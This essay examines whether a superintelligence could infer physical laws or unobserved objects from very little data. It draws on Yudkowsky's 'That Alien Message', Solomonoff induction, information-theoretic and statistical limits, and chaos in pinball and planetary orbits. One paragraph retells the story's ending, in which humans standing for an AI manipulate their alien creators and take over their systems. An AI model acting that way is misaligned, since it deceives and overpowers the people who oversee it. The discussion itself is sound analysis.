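# Could a superintelligence infer unobserved phenomena from limited data?

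## What the claim says

The word "superintelligence" usually means a reasoner far better than the best humans in nearly every domain. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree partly about how much data such a reasoner would need. Astronomers had recorded the positions of the planets for many centuries before Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. More than two centuries later, Einstein replaced that law with general relativity, the theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Some writers hold that a good enough reasoner could skip most of this record and work out laws of physics, or the existence of things it had never observed, from a few images.

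The superintelligence in these arguments is bound by the physical laws of our universe. Within that limit, Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, assume it has arbitrarily high cognitive ability and any amount of memory and computing power. It therefore has to learn about the world from signals that reach it, and the dispute is over how much it can infer from a small number of them.

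The best-known statement of the optimistic view is *That Alien Message*, a May 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post is half short story and half essay.

### The flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness one at a time, a second apart, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Although the stars lie at different distances, the changes reach the Earth at regular intervals, which would not happen anywhere else. People record each brightening or dimming as a binary digit, which gives them one bit of data a second.

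The string is far from random. It falls into groups of 32 bits, and the second group differs from the first in only 7 places. After 16,384 bits the sequence starts to repeat approximately, like the rows of a picture 512 cells wide. The sequence ends after a month and a half, with 256 such rows. The total is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many phone photographs.

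Neighbouring cells in a row resemble each other more than neighbouring cells in a column do, which is odd for an ordinary flat picture. After years of work, two explanations survive. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two (Yudkowsky writes "3+2"). The other is that the grid is the starting state of a cellular automaton, a board of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists occasionally show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. They give no credit to elaborate models fitted to the whole grid.

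A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits make it clear that it shows the same 3+2-dimensional objects, slightly moved, and that no leading automaton theory would produce it. Physicists write equations of motion. The third grid, after another ten years, shows how the motions themselves change, and it forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted. By then, forty years after the first grid, the physicists have worked out most of the dynamics of an alien universe from four pictures, about two megabytes in all.

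In the last part of Yudkowsky's story, the humans turn out to be running inside a computer that belongs to the aliens, who are rather dim and so slow that three of their days last half a billion human years. The humans study the aliens, talk their way onto the alien internet and take over. The story comes up in arguments about AI risk because the humans represent an AI and the aliens represent us.

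A story cannot be evidence that things would go this way, since its author decides what the fifth grid looks like. Commenters on the post mentioned Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, in which scientists also work on a message from the stars but the outcome is quite different. The argument therefore has to rest on the essay in the middle of the post.

Its moral is that even Einstein used his evidence with hopeless inefficiency. Yudkowsky gives two supporting reasons. Mathematics can run ahead of observation: Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, before Einstein had any use for it, and Yudkowsky thinks our mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and calculus even if they had lived in a very different sort of world. And the laws of physics are, in his view, not very complicated in absolute terms, so that a thorough search through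 simple theories would come across them. Then comes the sentence that people quote.

Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The theory might not be its leading hypothesis "compared to Newtonian mechanics", but it would already be "under direct consideration". He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

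One early commenter saw a gap between the story and this sentence. The humans in the story do not start from the grids alone. They have lived in a world of their own, rich in sights and experiments, and they bring a mature science to the first flicker. A machine that had only ever received three frames would have none of that. Yudkowsky's remarks about mathematics answer part of the objection, because a machine could do mathematics without a window. They do not supply the experience of solid objects, light and cameras that tells a human what a picture is. (A real AI with access to the internet would have all this secondhand, as another commenter pointed out, but then the three frames are no longer the whole of its data.)

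### Priors, posteriors and bits of evidence

"Bayesian" in the webcam sentence refers to a rule for revising probabilities. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, called the prior, before looking at the data, and then revises it to a posterior. The size of the revision depends on how probable the data would be under each hypothesis.

Suppose the reasoner is comparing two laws of falling, A and B, and starts out thinking A is eight times as probable as B. Its prior for B is then 1/9, or about 11 per cent. It then makes a measurement whose result is four times as probable if B is true as if A is true. The odds in favour of A drop from 8 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the posterior for B is 1/3. A bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so this measurement supplied two bits for B, and a third would make the two laws equally probable.

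If A and B had made the result equally probable, the odds would have stayed at 8 to 1, however precise the measurement. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics and general relativity predict practically the same motion over three frames of the apple's fall, so the fall cannot shift the odds between them by any useful amount. Yudkowsky seems to concede this in his qualification, which leaves the standing of general relativity dependent almost entirely on the prior.

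Finding the right hypothesis among more candidates takes more bits of evidence. In an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky considers how much evidence would give the right hypothesis in a pool of 100,000,000 more than half the probability. If the candidates start out equally likely, it takes about 27 bits, because 27 doublings multiply the odds by 134 million. A 20-bit test, which a false hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, would still leave around a hundred wrong candidates along with the right one.

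A bit of evidence differs from a bit of data. Each grid in the story holds over four million bits of data, but many of them repeat what their neighbours have already shown, and most may have no bearing on a given question. Yudkowsky lists three limits in *That Alien Message*. One bit of data cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability; a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version; and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation across the worlds the reasoner thinks probable. He objects to the assumption that, because a limit exists, it must lie near human performance. He sets the limit by Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal that weighs every possible program as an explanation of the data. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to it.

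A more efficient reasoner needs fewer observations to reach the same conclusion. If one reasoner can rule out half of the remaining candidates with each observation and another only a quarter, the first needs about 30 observations to narrow a billion candidates to one, and the second needs about 72. That is a large advantage, and it could be decisive in a race. But it reduces the number of observations only by a constant factor, and it doesn't help if the observations have no bearing on the question.

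### Entertaining, favouring, establishing

The webcam sentence can mean at least three things. The reasoner might merely entertain general relativity, meaning that the theory occurs to it. It might favour the theory, giving it a substantial probability. Or it might establish the theory, meaning that it has enough evidence to rely on the theory when something is at stake.

A reasoner can entertain a hypothesis with very little data. If it goes through all possible hypotheses in some order, it will eventually reach general relativity without a webcam. One critic in the comments said that a single bit is enough to generate every hypothesis about the universe, but that the reasoner then faces an infinite and "very flat search space". The physicist who blogs as titotal, in a reply that takes the sentence in a stronger sense, makes the same point with the example of a monkey that types out Newton's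 equations without deducing anything.

Yudkowsky plainly means more than that, since "under direct consideration" suggests a short list. How short depends on who is considering the theories. A human physicist can seriously work on only a handful at a time, so it is already impressive for a human to have the right one among them. *Einstein's Arrogance* is based on this idea. Einstein reportedly said that if an eclipse expedition failed to confirm general relativity, he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends him by arguing that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to single out those equations from the vast space of possible ones. It would be a strange coincidence, he argues, if Einstein had just enough evidence to notice the theory but too little to be confident of it. On this view, considering the right theory is nearly the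 same achievement as establishing it.

The argument does not carry over easily to the superintelligence. A machine that can consider a hundred million theories at once needs no evidence to have the right one among them, provided the theory is simple enough to make the list. The more powerful the reasoner is, the less it means that a particular hypothesis has occurred to it. So the webcam sentence may well be true at the first strength, but that would tell us rather little about what the machine could do with three frames. It would need to be able to act on the right theory, and for that it has to know which of its hundred million candidates to trust.

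The sentence also implies a claim about Newtonian mechanics. If general relativity need not be dominant "compared to Newtonian mechanics", then Newtonian mechanics presumably ranks high among the hypotheses after three frames. That puts Newton's theory at the second strength, and the support for it has to come from either the apple or the prior.

### Laws and particular facts

General relativity is a law that holds everywhere. Many of the things a superintelligence might want to know, such as whether the Moon, the Sun or Neptune exists, could have been different under the same laws. Could a reasoner that has spent its whole existence in a windowless room infer that they exist?

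A superintelligence that can observe only a room has some chance of inferring the law of gravity, because objects in the room are subject to it. An apple that rolls off the table falls under the same law that keeps the Moon in orbit, though its fall may be a poor example or impossible to measure well enough. The room may contain no evidence of the Moon itself. The laws of physics allow a planet to have no moon or dozens, so a reasoner that knew every law perfectly would still have to find out how many its planet had.

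The Sun is the easiest of the three to infer. Wood and apples grow with energy from light, and a reasoner that understood enough chemistry could ask where the energy came from and suspect a powerful source outside. The Moon has a much fainter effect, a slight daily variation in the pull of gravity that a sensitive instrument could detect but a webcam could not. Neptune orbits at 30 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and its influence on the room is weaker still. The reasoner could hypothesize a planet at that distance, but nothing in the room gives it a reason to prefer that hypothesis to a planet at 20 or 45 times the Earth's distance, or to no planet at all.

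This distinction came up early in the comments on *That Alien Message*. One commenter, Marcello, listed what an AI might learn from a video of a falling rock: the strength of gravity on our planet, the density of the air, the chemical make-up of the ground, and the fact that its makers see in colour, since the camera records red, green and blue. Apart from the law of fall, these are all particular facts. Other commenters replied that three colour values per pixel discard most of the spectrum needed to work out the chemistry, and that many alien species could have shot the same video, so it would not settle the psychology of its makers. In the story, the humans do work out how the aliens evolved and how to manipulate them. They have had millennia of further frames by then, but evolutionary history is full of accidents, and inferring all this requires much more than getting from four grids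 to a set of equations.

Inferring a law can also require inferring an unobserved fact. As titotal notes, a reasoner that explains the falling apple by Newton's law, as an attraction between masses, also has to posit the Earth, an unseen body off screen some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

### Laplace and Sherlock Holmes

The idea of a mind that could use a formula to work out everything in the universe is much older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, for one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it. In the passage that Heninger and Johnson quote, he wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. He thought that astronomy gave a faint idea of such an intelligence, but that the human mind would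 always remain infinitely far from it.

Laplace's intelligence and the webcam superintelligence have different tasks, though they look similar. Laplace's intelligence starts with the laws of nature and complete data about one moment, and calculates all the other moments. A reasoner with three frames of an apple has almost no data and no laws. Its entire task is to guess what exists, which Laplace's intelligence never has to do.

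A closer parallel comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's novel *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), in which Sherlock Holmes writes in a magazine article that a logician could infer "the possibility of an Atlantic or a Niagara" from a drop of water, without having seen or heard of either. As with the apple, the data are tiny and the conclusion is about something vast and unobserved. But Holmes claims only that the logician could infer the possibility. From a drop of water, a good logician might learn that water flows and collects in hollows, and hence that a very large hollow could hold an ocean. These general properties of water don't determine whether the Earth has such a hollow, or where.

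## The case from ideal inference

Holmes never explains how much information a drop of water holds or how the logician would extract it, but Yudkowsky's claim about the apple draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures how long a description a thing needs. The argument is roughly that a reasoner who favours simple hypotheses will give the laws of physics a relatively high prior, because physicists can write them down in very little space. A few photographs hold millions of bits of data, far more than the laws take up, so they might be enough to single out the laws.

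People who defend the claim in online discussions have tried to quantify the first step. One estimated that general relativity could be written as a Python program of a few thousand bits, and thought writing it would take an afternoon, given a computer of unlimited power to run it on. Another guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, would fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Both figures are guesses, since nobody posted the program.

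Suppose that each bit of length halves a hypothesis's prior probability. An 8,000-bit hypothesis then starts with a probability of about 1 in 2^8000, and it takes about 8,000 bits of evidence to offset that. A 640-by-480-pixel webcam frame with 24 bits of colour per pixel holds about 7.4 million bits of data, and three frames hold about 22 million. If only 0.04 per cent of those bits each supplied a full bit of evidence about the laws, the reasoner would have enough, which makes the claim less outlandish than it first sounds.

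The three limits that Yudkowsky accepts in *That Alien Message* all affect how many of the 22 million bits can count. On average, one bit of data removes at most half of the remaining probability, and often less. Suppose every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 together have 90 per cent of the probability. The bit then has a 90 per cent chance of removing 10 per cent of the probability and a 10 per cent chance of removing 90 per cent. The average is 18 per cent, compared with the maximum of 50 per cent when the probability is evenly split.

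Film is also redundant. Most pixels resemble their neighbours, and most of the second frame repeats the first. If the three frames compress to a tenth of their size, the reasoner has 2.2 million bits. Many of those bits will not be evidence about the laws of physics, because they describe the grain of the table or the paint on the wall, and the laws allow all sorts of tables and walls.

Yudkowsky thinks that an enormous amount is left over even so. To picture the limit, he asks readers to imagine simulating every possible universe with simple physics, on a computer of infinite power, and looking for the ones in which the observed data turn up. Any bit with the slightest correlation to some feature of the environment, across all those universes, then gives information about that feature. (He remarks that, taken literally, this procedure would create every computable sentient being inside the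 computation, and is glad that it is only a formalism.)

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published the formal version of this idea in 1964. It requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x of zeros and ones, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer print x. A universal computer can imitate any other computer, given the right instructions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives a string of a million ones as an example of low complexity, because a few words describe it. A random string usually has no description shorter than itself.

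Solomonoff's reasoner receives its data as one long string. Before it sees anything, it gives the following probability to the data starting with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over every minimal program p whose output starts with x, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program is minimal if it would no longer print x after losing any bits from its end. M(x) is also the chance that the computer prints x if its program is chosen by coin flips. A given 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts, and a given 20-bit program about once in a million.

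*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the extra weight for short programs from treating all programs equally. A program that needs only 10 bits can be written as a 1,000-bit program in 2^990 ways, because the remaining 990 bits can be anything. A program that needs 20 bits can be written in only 2^980 ways. If every 1,000-bit program has the same probability, the shorter program gets 1,024 times as much weight.

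The reasoner predicts the next bit by dividing the probability of the longer string by the probability of the string so far, so the chance of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). This is Bayes' rule with programs as the hypotheses. Each new bit rules out the programs that predicted a different bit, and the others keep their relative weights. After ten zeros, for example, a reasoner with an ordinary computer will consider another zero more likely than a one, because a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that counts to ten and then switches to ones.

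The procedure can infer unobserved things from observed data because its programs can describe whole worlds. Suppose the shortest programs that print the film of the apple all simulate a large mass below the edge of the picture. The reasoner then believes in the mass as firmly as it believes in those programs. It will also expect the law governing the apple's motion to hold in places it has never seen, because a law with an exception for distant galaxies requires a longer program. If the exception adds 100 bits, the program with the exception starts out about 10^30 times less probable.

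### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff later proved that this procedure learns to predict. Suppose the data come from some source μ, a computable rule that gives the probability of each next bit. The reasoner doesn't know μ. At every step, take the difference between the reasoner's probability for a zero and the probability under μ, and square it. Average this over the data that μ might produce, and add up the averages over an infinitely long sequence. The total, as Hutter gives it, obeys

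total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

apart from a constant that does not depend on μ. The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source. Since an infinite number of errors have a finite total, they must shrink towards zero.

The proof is easiest to follow when the source is deterministic. The program for its sequence has K bits, so M gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), however long it gets. That probability is the product of the probabilities that the reasoner gave to each bit in turn. Every surprising bit shrinks the product, but the product can never fall below 2^(−K), so the reasoner's total surprise is limited to K bits. A little algebra turns this into the limit on squared errors.

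With K = 8,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 2,770. Over three frames of film, or 22 million bits, this averages 0.000125 per bit, equivalent to the reasoner being off by about one percentage point every time. Always giving a 50 per cent chance to a zero would produce an average squared error of 0.25 on a deterministic sequence, or 2,000 times as much. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a related limit for this case of about 1.4 wrong guesses for each bit in the program. That is at most about 11,100 wrong guesses in 22 million, or one in 2,000.

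The figure of 8,000 bits is a guess at the length of the laws alone, whereas K(μ) is the complexity of everything that produces the data. If K(μ) were 8,000 bits, an ideal reasoner would predict nearly all of the film.

### The camera and the apple

To print a film of an apple, a program needs the laws of physics and an initial state with a planet, a table, an apple and a light source. It must also pick out a camera in that world and specify how the lens bends light, how the sensor turns light into numbers and in what order the numbers reach the reasoner. The part of a hypothesis that specifies how its world produces the data is called a bridge rule.

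K can be small even when the data are complex. Hutter considers an agent whose input is a video camera. Noise makes the data nearly incompressible, but he assumes that the noisy world follows simple rules, so the source of the data still has a short description. One could likewise treat the apple and the table in the scene as products of chance. But then even someone who knew μ exactly could not predict what would be in the picture, and the theorem only guarantees that the reasoner will come to predict about as well as that person.

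In an online discussion of the webcam claim, a defender argued that a couple of megabytes of image data would be more than enough for AIXI, Hutter's design for an agent that acts on Solomonoff's probabilities. A critic replied that bridge rules make up most of the length of the hypotheses AIXI considers. To get to Newtonian gravity, AIXI has to infer that a camera is taking a photo on an Earth-sized planet with apples, which is much more complex than the laws themselves. An extra bit of bridge rule lowers a hypothesis's probability as much as an extra bit of physics, so the critic guessed that AIXI would mostly believe in worlds with more complicated laws than Newton's but simpler bridge rules. For example, if the laws act directly on coloured cells in a grid, the hypothesis doesn't have to describe a lens.

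The defender called this a good point but doubted that bridge rules are so long. Even a thousand separate items, each about as complex as Newtonian physics, might fit into a few megabytes. The defender therefore found it plausible that general relativity, quantum field theory, a megabyte of bridge rules and some data about local conditions would be enough. For a video of an apple falling in a forest, the defender thought a gigabyte of data might be enough.

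The defender's own figure of a megabyte greatly weakens the example of the three frames. A megabyte is 8 million bits, a thousand times the earlier value of K. With this value, the theorem allows about 11.1 million wrong guesses on the three frames, a deterministic film of 22 million bits, and guessing by coin flip would do equally well. On a gigabyte of video, or 8 billion bits, 11.1 million wrong guesses are only 0.14 per cent of the total. So the defender may be right about a gigabyte, but that is several hundred times as much data as three frames.

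These limits are worst cases, and an ideal reasoner would surely predict three frames better than chance. It would soon notice that neighbouring pixels look alike and that each frame resembles the last. It could learn both patterns without learning any physics, so good predictions over three frames do not show that it has found the laws of physics. The theorem also does not specify when the errors occur. A reasoner could predict the wall and the table almost perfectly and make most of its errors on the few pixels where the apple is moving.

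Predicting the apple's motion does little to shorten the program. Suppose the reasoner has already learned what the apple looks like from the first two frames. A program without any law of motion can simply state where the apple is in the third frame. There are 307,200 pixels, so this takes about 18 bits, or 25 if the picture shows the position to a tenth of a pixel in each direction. A law of motion can therefore save at most 25 bits by predicting the position, while general relativity takes thousands of bits to specify. The laws of physics would have to save the rest by helping to explain other things in the picture, such as the shadows, the colours and the shape of the apple. Perhaps those savings add up to enough, but nobody in the discussion tried to calculate them.

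More data would help with these problems, but the theorem is only about predicting the data, so more data of the same kind can't settle a question whose answer doesn't affect it. For example, two programs could print the same film forever, one for a world with a distant planet and one for a world without it. The film would never change the relative odds of the two programs, and a reasoner would predict it equally well in either world. The reasoner could therefore satisfy the theorem and still be wrong about the planet. Hutter's earlier paper *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents the theorem as the justification for using Solomonoff's method on long sequences of low complexity, whereas three frames of a cluttered room are a short sequence from a source that may be quite complex.

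### What the world has to be like

To get from a few images to something unseen, the argument needs at least four assumptions about the world.

- The source of the data is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter say that every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, replies that this is still an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".
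- The laws are simple in the language that the reasoner uses. General relativity and quantum field theory both look short on paper, but physicists have not yet established a theory that combines them, so nobody knows how long the complete laws are.
- The laws that govern the apple also hold elsewhere. Solomonoff's prior favours this because exceptions cost bits. But the prior is only a starting point, and it doesn't stop the world from having exceptions.
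- The unseen thing is correlated with the data. If it isn't, no amount of intelligence can get it out of them.

The first three conditions may well hold in our universe, and science seems to have made much progress by assuming they do. Whether the fourth holds depends on the unseen thing. The Earth below the edge of the picture meets it easily, but Neptune hardly does for an observer in a closed room.

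### Which computer?

Critics of Solomonoff induction have two well-known objections that go deeper than the length of the bridge rules. One is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a "natural" universal computer with a "gruesome" one. On the natural computer, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the program that prints some zeros and then ones. The gruesome computer has different built-in operations, and on it the second program is shorter. A reasoner that uses this computer may expect a one after ten zeros, and it is following Solomonoff's procedure just as faithfully as its natural colleague. (The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.)

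The same goes for physics. An engineer could design a computer with Einstein's equations built in, so that general relativity took one short instruction. The engineer could also build in the rule that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. Unless one computer is the right one for measuring simplicity, it's not clear that the laws of physics can be simple in absolute terms, as Yudkowsky holds they are.

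One reply is that the choice of computer makes only a limited difference. A universal computer can imitate any other, so the gruesome computer can run the natural computer's shortest program if code for imitating the natural one is placed first. A string's complexity on one computer therefore exceeds its complexity on another by at most the length of this code. If the code is 10,000 bits long, the limit on squared error in the example with K = 8,000 rises from about 2,770 to about 6,240, which is still very small for 22 million bits of film.

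But the code could be much longer than that. Sterkenburg points out that two fixed computers agree ever more closely on the average complexity per bit as the string grows, but that for any given string, one can choose two computers whose values for its complexity differ by "literally anything". Defenders of the method say that this doesn't matter in the long run, because reasoners with different computers almost surely end up making the same predictions if they see enough data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* says that the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of computer. Neth grants this for the sake of argument. But a long-run guarantee is not much help with the webcam claim, which is about three frames.

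Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice matters when there is little data, and suggest putting everything one already knows in front of the data. This makes sense for a superintelligence that has read a physics library, because its data include the library and the three frames are a small addition.

A defender could also say that general relativity is short in every language people have found useful, and that the builders of a superintelligence will presumably use one of those. This seems right to me, but people developed these languages, and the mathematics in them, in the same world that the superintelligence is supposed to infer from three frames. By choosing one of them, the builders may be passing on some of that experience.

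### No machine can run it

The other objection is that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose a program is meant to learn every computable pattern. A second program can run the first and always print whichever next bit the first gives a lower probability. The second program's output is a computable pattern, yet the first program never gives the correct next bit more than a 50 per cent chance. So every predictor that a machine can run fails to learn some computable pattern. Solomonoff induction learns them all, so no machine can run it.

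Solomonoff answered that his method could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for methods that a computer can run. A programmer might, for example, consider only programs that finish within a certain number of steps, and raise that limit as computers get faster. Sterkenburg objects that Putnam's argument applies to each of these approximations, so they all lose the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He adds that any predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some suitably chosen computer, so the advice to approximate it gives little guidance.

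Neth shows that this answer also undermines the reply about the long run. Reasoners with different computers come to agree because none of them rules out any computable sequence. A reasoner that a machine can run must give probability zero to at least one such sequence, and two of these reasoners may rule out different ones. They could then see the same data forever without agreeing, and might even move towards complete disagreement. A defender can therefore appeal to agreement in the long run or to approximations that run on real machines, but not to both. Neth doubts that a defender can avoid this choice by saying that the machine's real beliefs are Solomonoff's and that it only uses the approximation to calculate them, because a physical agent may not be able to have uncomputable beliefs.

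None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who uses Solomonoff induction only as an upper limit. Being unreachable does not make that limit less valid. But the limit only fails to rule out the feat, while the webcam claim is about what a machine would actually do.

How close a real machine could come to ideal inference depends on how it searches. It cannot try every program of up to 8,000 bits, because there are about 10^2408 of them. Trying a hundred million would cover only the programs of up to 25 bits. In the online discussion, the defender suggested a more selective method, in which the machine would build a rough working model of the scene, identify the symmetries in it, and look for simple theories with the same symmetries. Another participant objected that an ordinary computer probably can't simulate complicated quantum systems in a reasonable time, so a machine with limited computing power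 would end up with something easier to calculate, such as the classical equations of electromagnetism with a correction added.

Physicists have had great success looking for symmetries, but the strategy assumes that the world has symmetries of the kind the machine is looking for. Sterkenburg advises accepting that every learning method that can actually run makes restrictive assumptions, and thinking hard about which ones it should make. A superintelligence with the right assumptions might infer a remarkable amount from three frames, but those assumptions would have come from its designers or from earlier data.

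## Facts that leave no usable trace in the data

The argument from ideal inference depends on the unobserved phenomenon being correlated with the data. Sometimes there is no correlation. Often there is a faint one, but noise hides it, or too much has happened since for anyone to trace it back. Information theory, statistics and physics all limit what can be inferred in such cases, however clever the reasoner is.

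### Thinking adds no information

Suppose someone in another room tosses a coin and sends the result over a faulty line that swaps heads and tails one time in ten. A reasoner that receives the word "heads" can be 90 per cent sure that the coin landed heads, and studying the word for longer will not make it any surer.

Information theorists call the general result the data processing inequality. Let X be the fact, Y the data and Z the reasoner's conclusion, and suppose that X can affect Z only by way of Y. Then

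I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A coin toss is worth one bit. The message from the faulty line carries about 0.53 bits about it, so no conclusion from that message can carry more. If the data have no correlation with the fact at all, both sides are zero, which is one of the three limits that Yudkowsky accepts.

Greater intelligence can extract more from data, up to the limit of the information the data contain. A superintelligence might decipher a letter in a script that nobody alive can read, because the letter may still contain everything its writer meant to say. But if a photograph of a number plate is so blurred that a 3 and an 8 produce the same smudge, no amount of skill can tell them apart from the photograph. An image-sharpening program may produce a crisp 8, but the 8 comes from the pictures in its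 training data, which are a separate source of information about number plates.

The reasoner can also overcome the limit by collecting more data. If it asks for the result of the toss three times, and the line's errors are independent, the majority answer is right 97 per cent of the time. So the inequality is a much greater obstacle to a machine that has only three frames than to one that can make new observations, for example with a telescope.

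### Noise and the Cramér–Rao bound

Statisticians have a similar limit for measuring quantities. The Cramér–Rao bound applies to unbiased estimates, meaning those that are right on average over many repetitions. Under fairly mild conditions, the variance of such an estimate (its average squared error) obeys

variance ≥ 1/F

where F is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the probabilities of the data depend on the quantity.

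Suppose a kitchen scale's readings for an apple scatter around the true weight in a bell curve, with a typical error of 1 gram. After n independent weighings, F is n, so the typical error of an unbiased estimate is at least 1/√n grams, or 0.1 grams after 100 weighings. The average of the readings achieves this minimum, so a superintelligence using an unbiased method could not do better.

Faint effects take many measurements to detect because averaging reduces random error only by the square root of the number of measurements. If a single weighing is typically off by one gram, it takes a million weighings just to bring the typical error of the average down to a thousandth of a gram, the size of the change to be detected. Averaging also removes only the errors that vary. If the scale always reads two grams too high, the average of a million weighings will be precise but still two grams too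 high.

A biased estimate can also have a smaller error than this bound allows. Always answering "150 grams" gives an estimate with no variance, and it is exactly right for any apple that weighs 150 grams. A more sensible approach is to combine the readings with a prior, as a Bayesian reasoner does. If the reasoner knows that apples of this variety typically differ from their average by 20 grams, that is worth only a four-hundredth of a weighing. If it knows that a factory made the object to within 0.1 grams, that is worth 100 weighings. A precise prior can therefore replace a lot of data, as long as it is correct.

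### Chaos

Even a tiny measurement error can ruin a calculation if the system is chaotic, because the error then grows exponentially. If it starts at e₀, it reaches about e₀ × exp(t/τ) after a time t, where τ depends on the system. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, which happens at

T = τ × ln(E/e₀)

The initial error appears only inside the logarithm, so each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

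Pinball is a simple example. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. A player who knew the position a thousand times more precisely could predict about four more bounces.

Heninger and Johnson answer Laplace by arguing that, because of chaos, approximate knowledge of the present does not allow even an approximate forecast for long, though perfect knowledge might allow a perfect one. They list several sources of error besides imprecise instruments, including rounding in the calculation, outside forces that the model omits, and heat. Better work can reduce some of these errors, but quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can quickly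 amplify it to visible size. They say weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when they do worse than a guess based on historical climate records for the same place.

Heninger and Johnson concede that the climate records are still useful at that point. In relatively simple chaotic systems, a reasoner can reliably predict the statistics of the motion even when it cannot predict particular events, and they think a superintelligence could do this better than people. The exceptions they give are systems whose statistics may change unpredictably over time and systems that may settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how they started. Some regularities remain even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. A superintelligence might find others that people have missed, but it could not recover most of the detail.

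Several people who replied to Heninger and Johnson on the forum LessWrong thought that one can infer little from the argument about how powerful a superintelligence would be. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and so doesn't need to predict 12 bounces. A planner can likewise choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. Another commenter pointed out that a machine can be far from omniscient and still far more capable than humans. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another online reply, objects that such arguments prove too much, since the same reasoning applied to humans would imply that they can't achieve much either.

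These are good replies to the argument that chaos would make a superintelligence weak. They don't show that it could infer an unobserved fact, because it can't choose a more convenient fact to infer. A player who keeps the ball under control for the rest of the game still can't work out from its present position where it was 12 bounces ago.

### The orbit of the Earth

The motion of the planets is one of the best-understood problems in physics, and we can calculate it very accurately for a few thousand years into the past or future. But over longer timescales, it too is chaotic.

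In *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), Laskar describes how he found this out in the 1980s, when computers were too slow to follow every planet around the Sun for hundreds of millions of years. He averaged out the planets' motion along their orbits, which left about 150,000 terms describing how the orbits slowly change shape and direction. The computer could then advance 500 years at a time instead of half a day, and it covered 200 million years in a few hours.

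The calculation showed that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. After 100 million years, an error of 15 metres grows to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the calculation can no longer be used to tell even which side of the Sun the Earth is on. Later simulations that directly followed the planets confirmed this rate.

At this rate, reducing the 15-metre error to 15 millimetres would extend the calculation by only 30 million years. Knowing the Earth's position to the width of an atom would extend it to about 210 million years, less than a twentieth of the Earth's age. For longer periods, the necessary precision is no longer physically meaningful. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) calculates that a shift of 150 metres after 500 million years corresponds to an initial error of about 10^−42 metres,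 some ten million times smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to break down.

The limit applies to the past as well as the future, because Newton's equations work in both directions. Laskar explicitly applies it to attempts to "retrieve" the planets' motion beyond 100 million years. For a detailed history of the orbits, the practical limit is nearer 50 million years, so present-day measurements of the planets do not determine the Earth's orbit in the time of the dinosaurs, and astronomers can only calculate many possible histories. *A secular solar system resonance that disrupts the dominant cycle* (2024) notes that what a simulation shows for 1.5 billion years ago may be what happened 600 million years ago.

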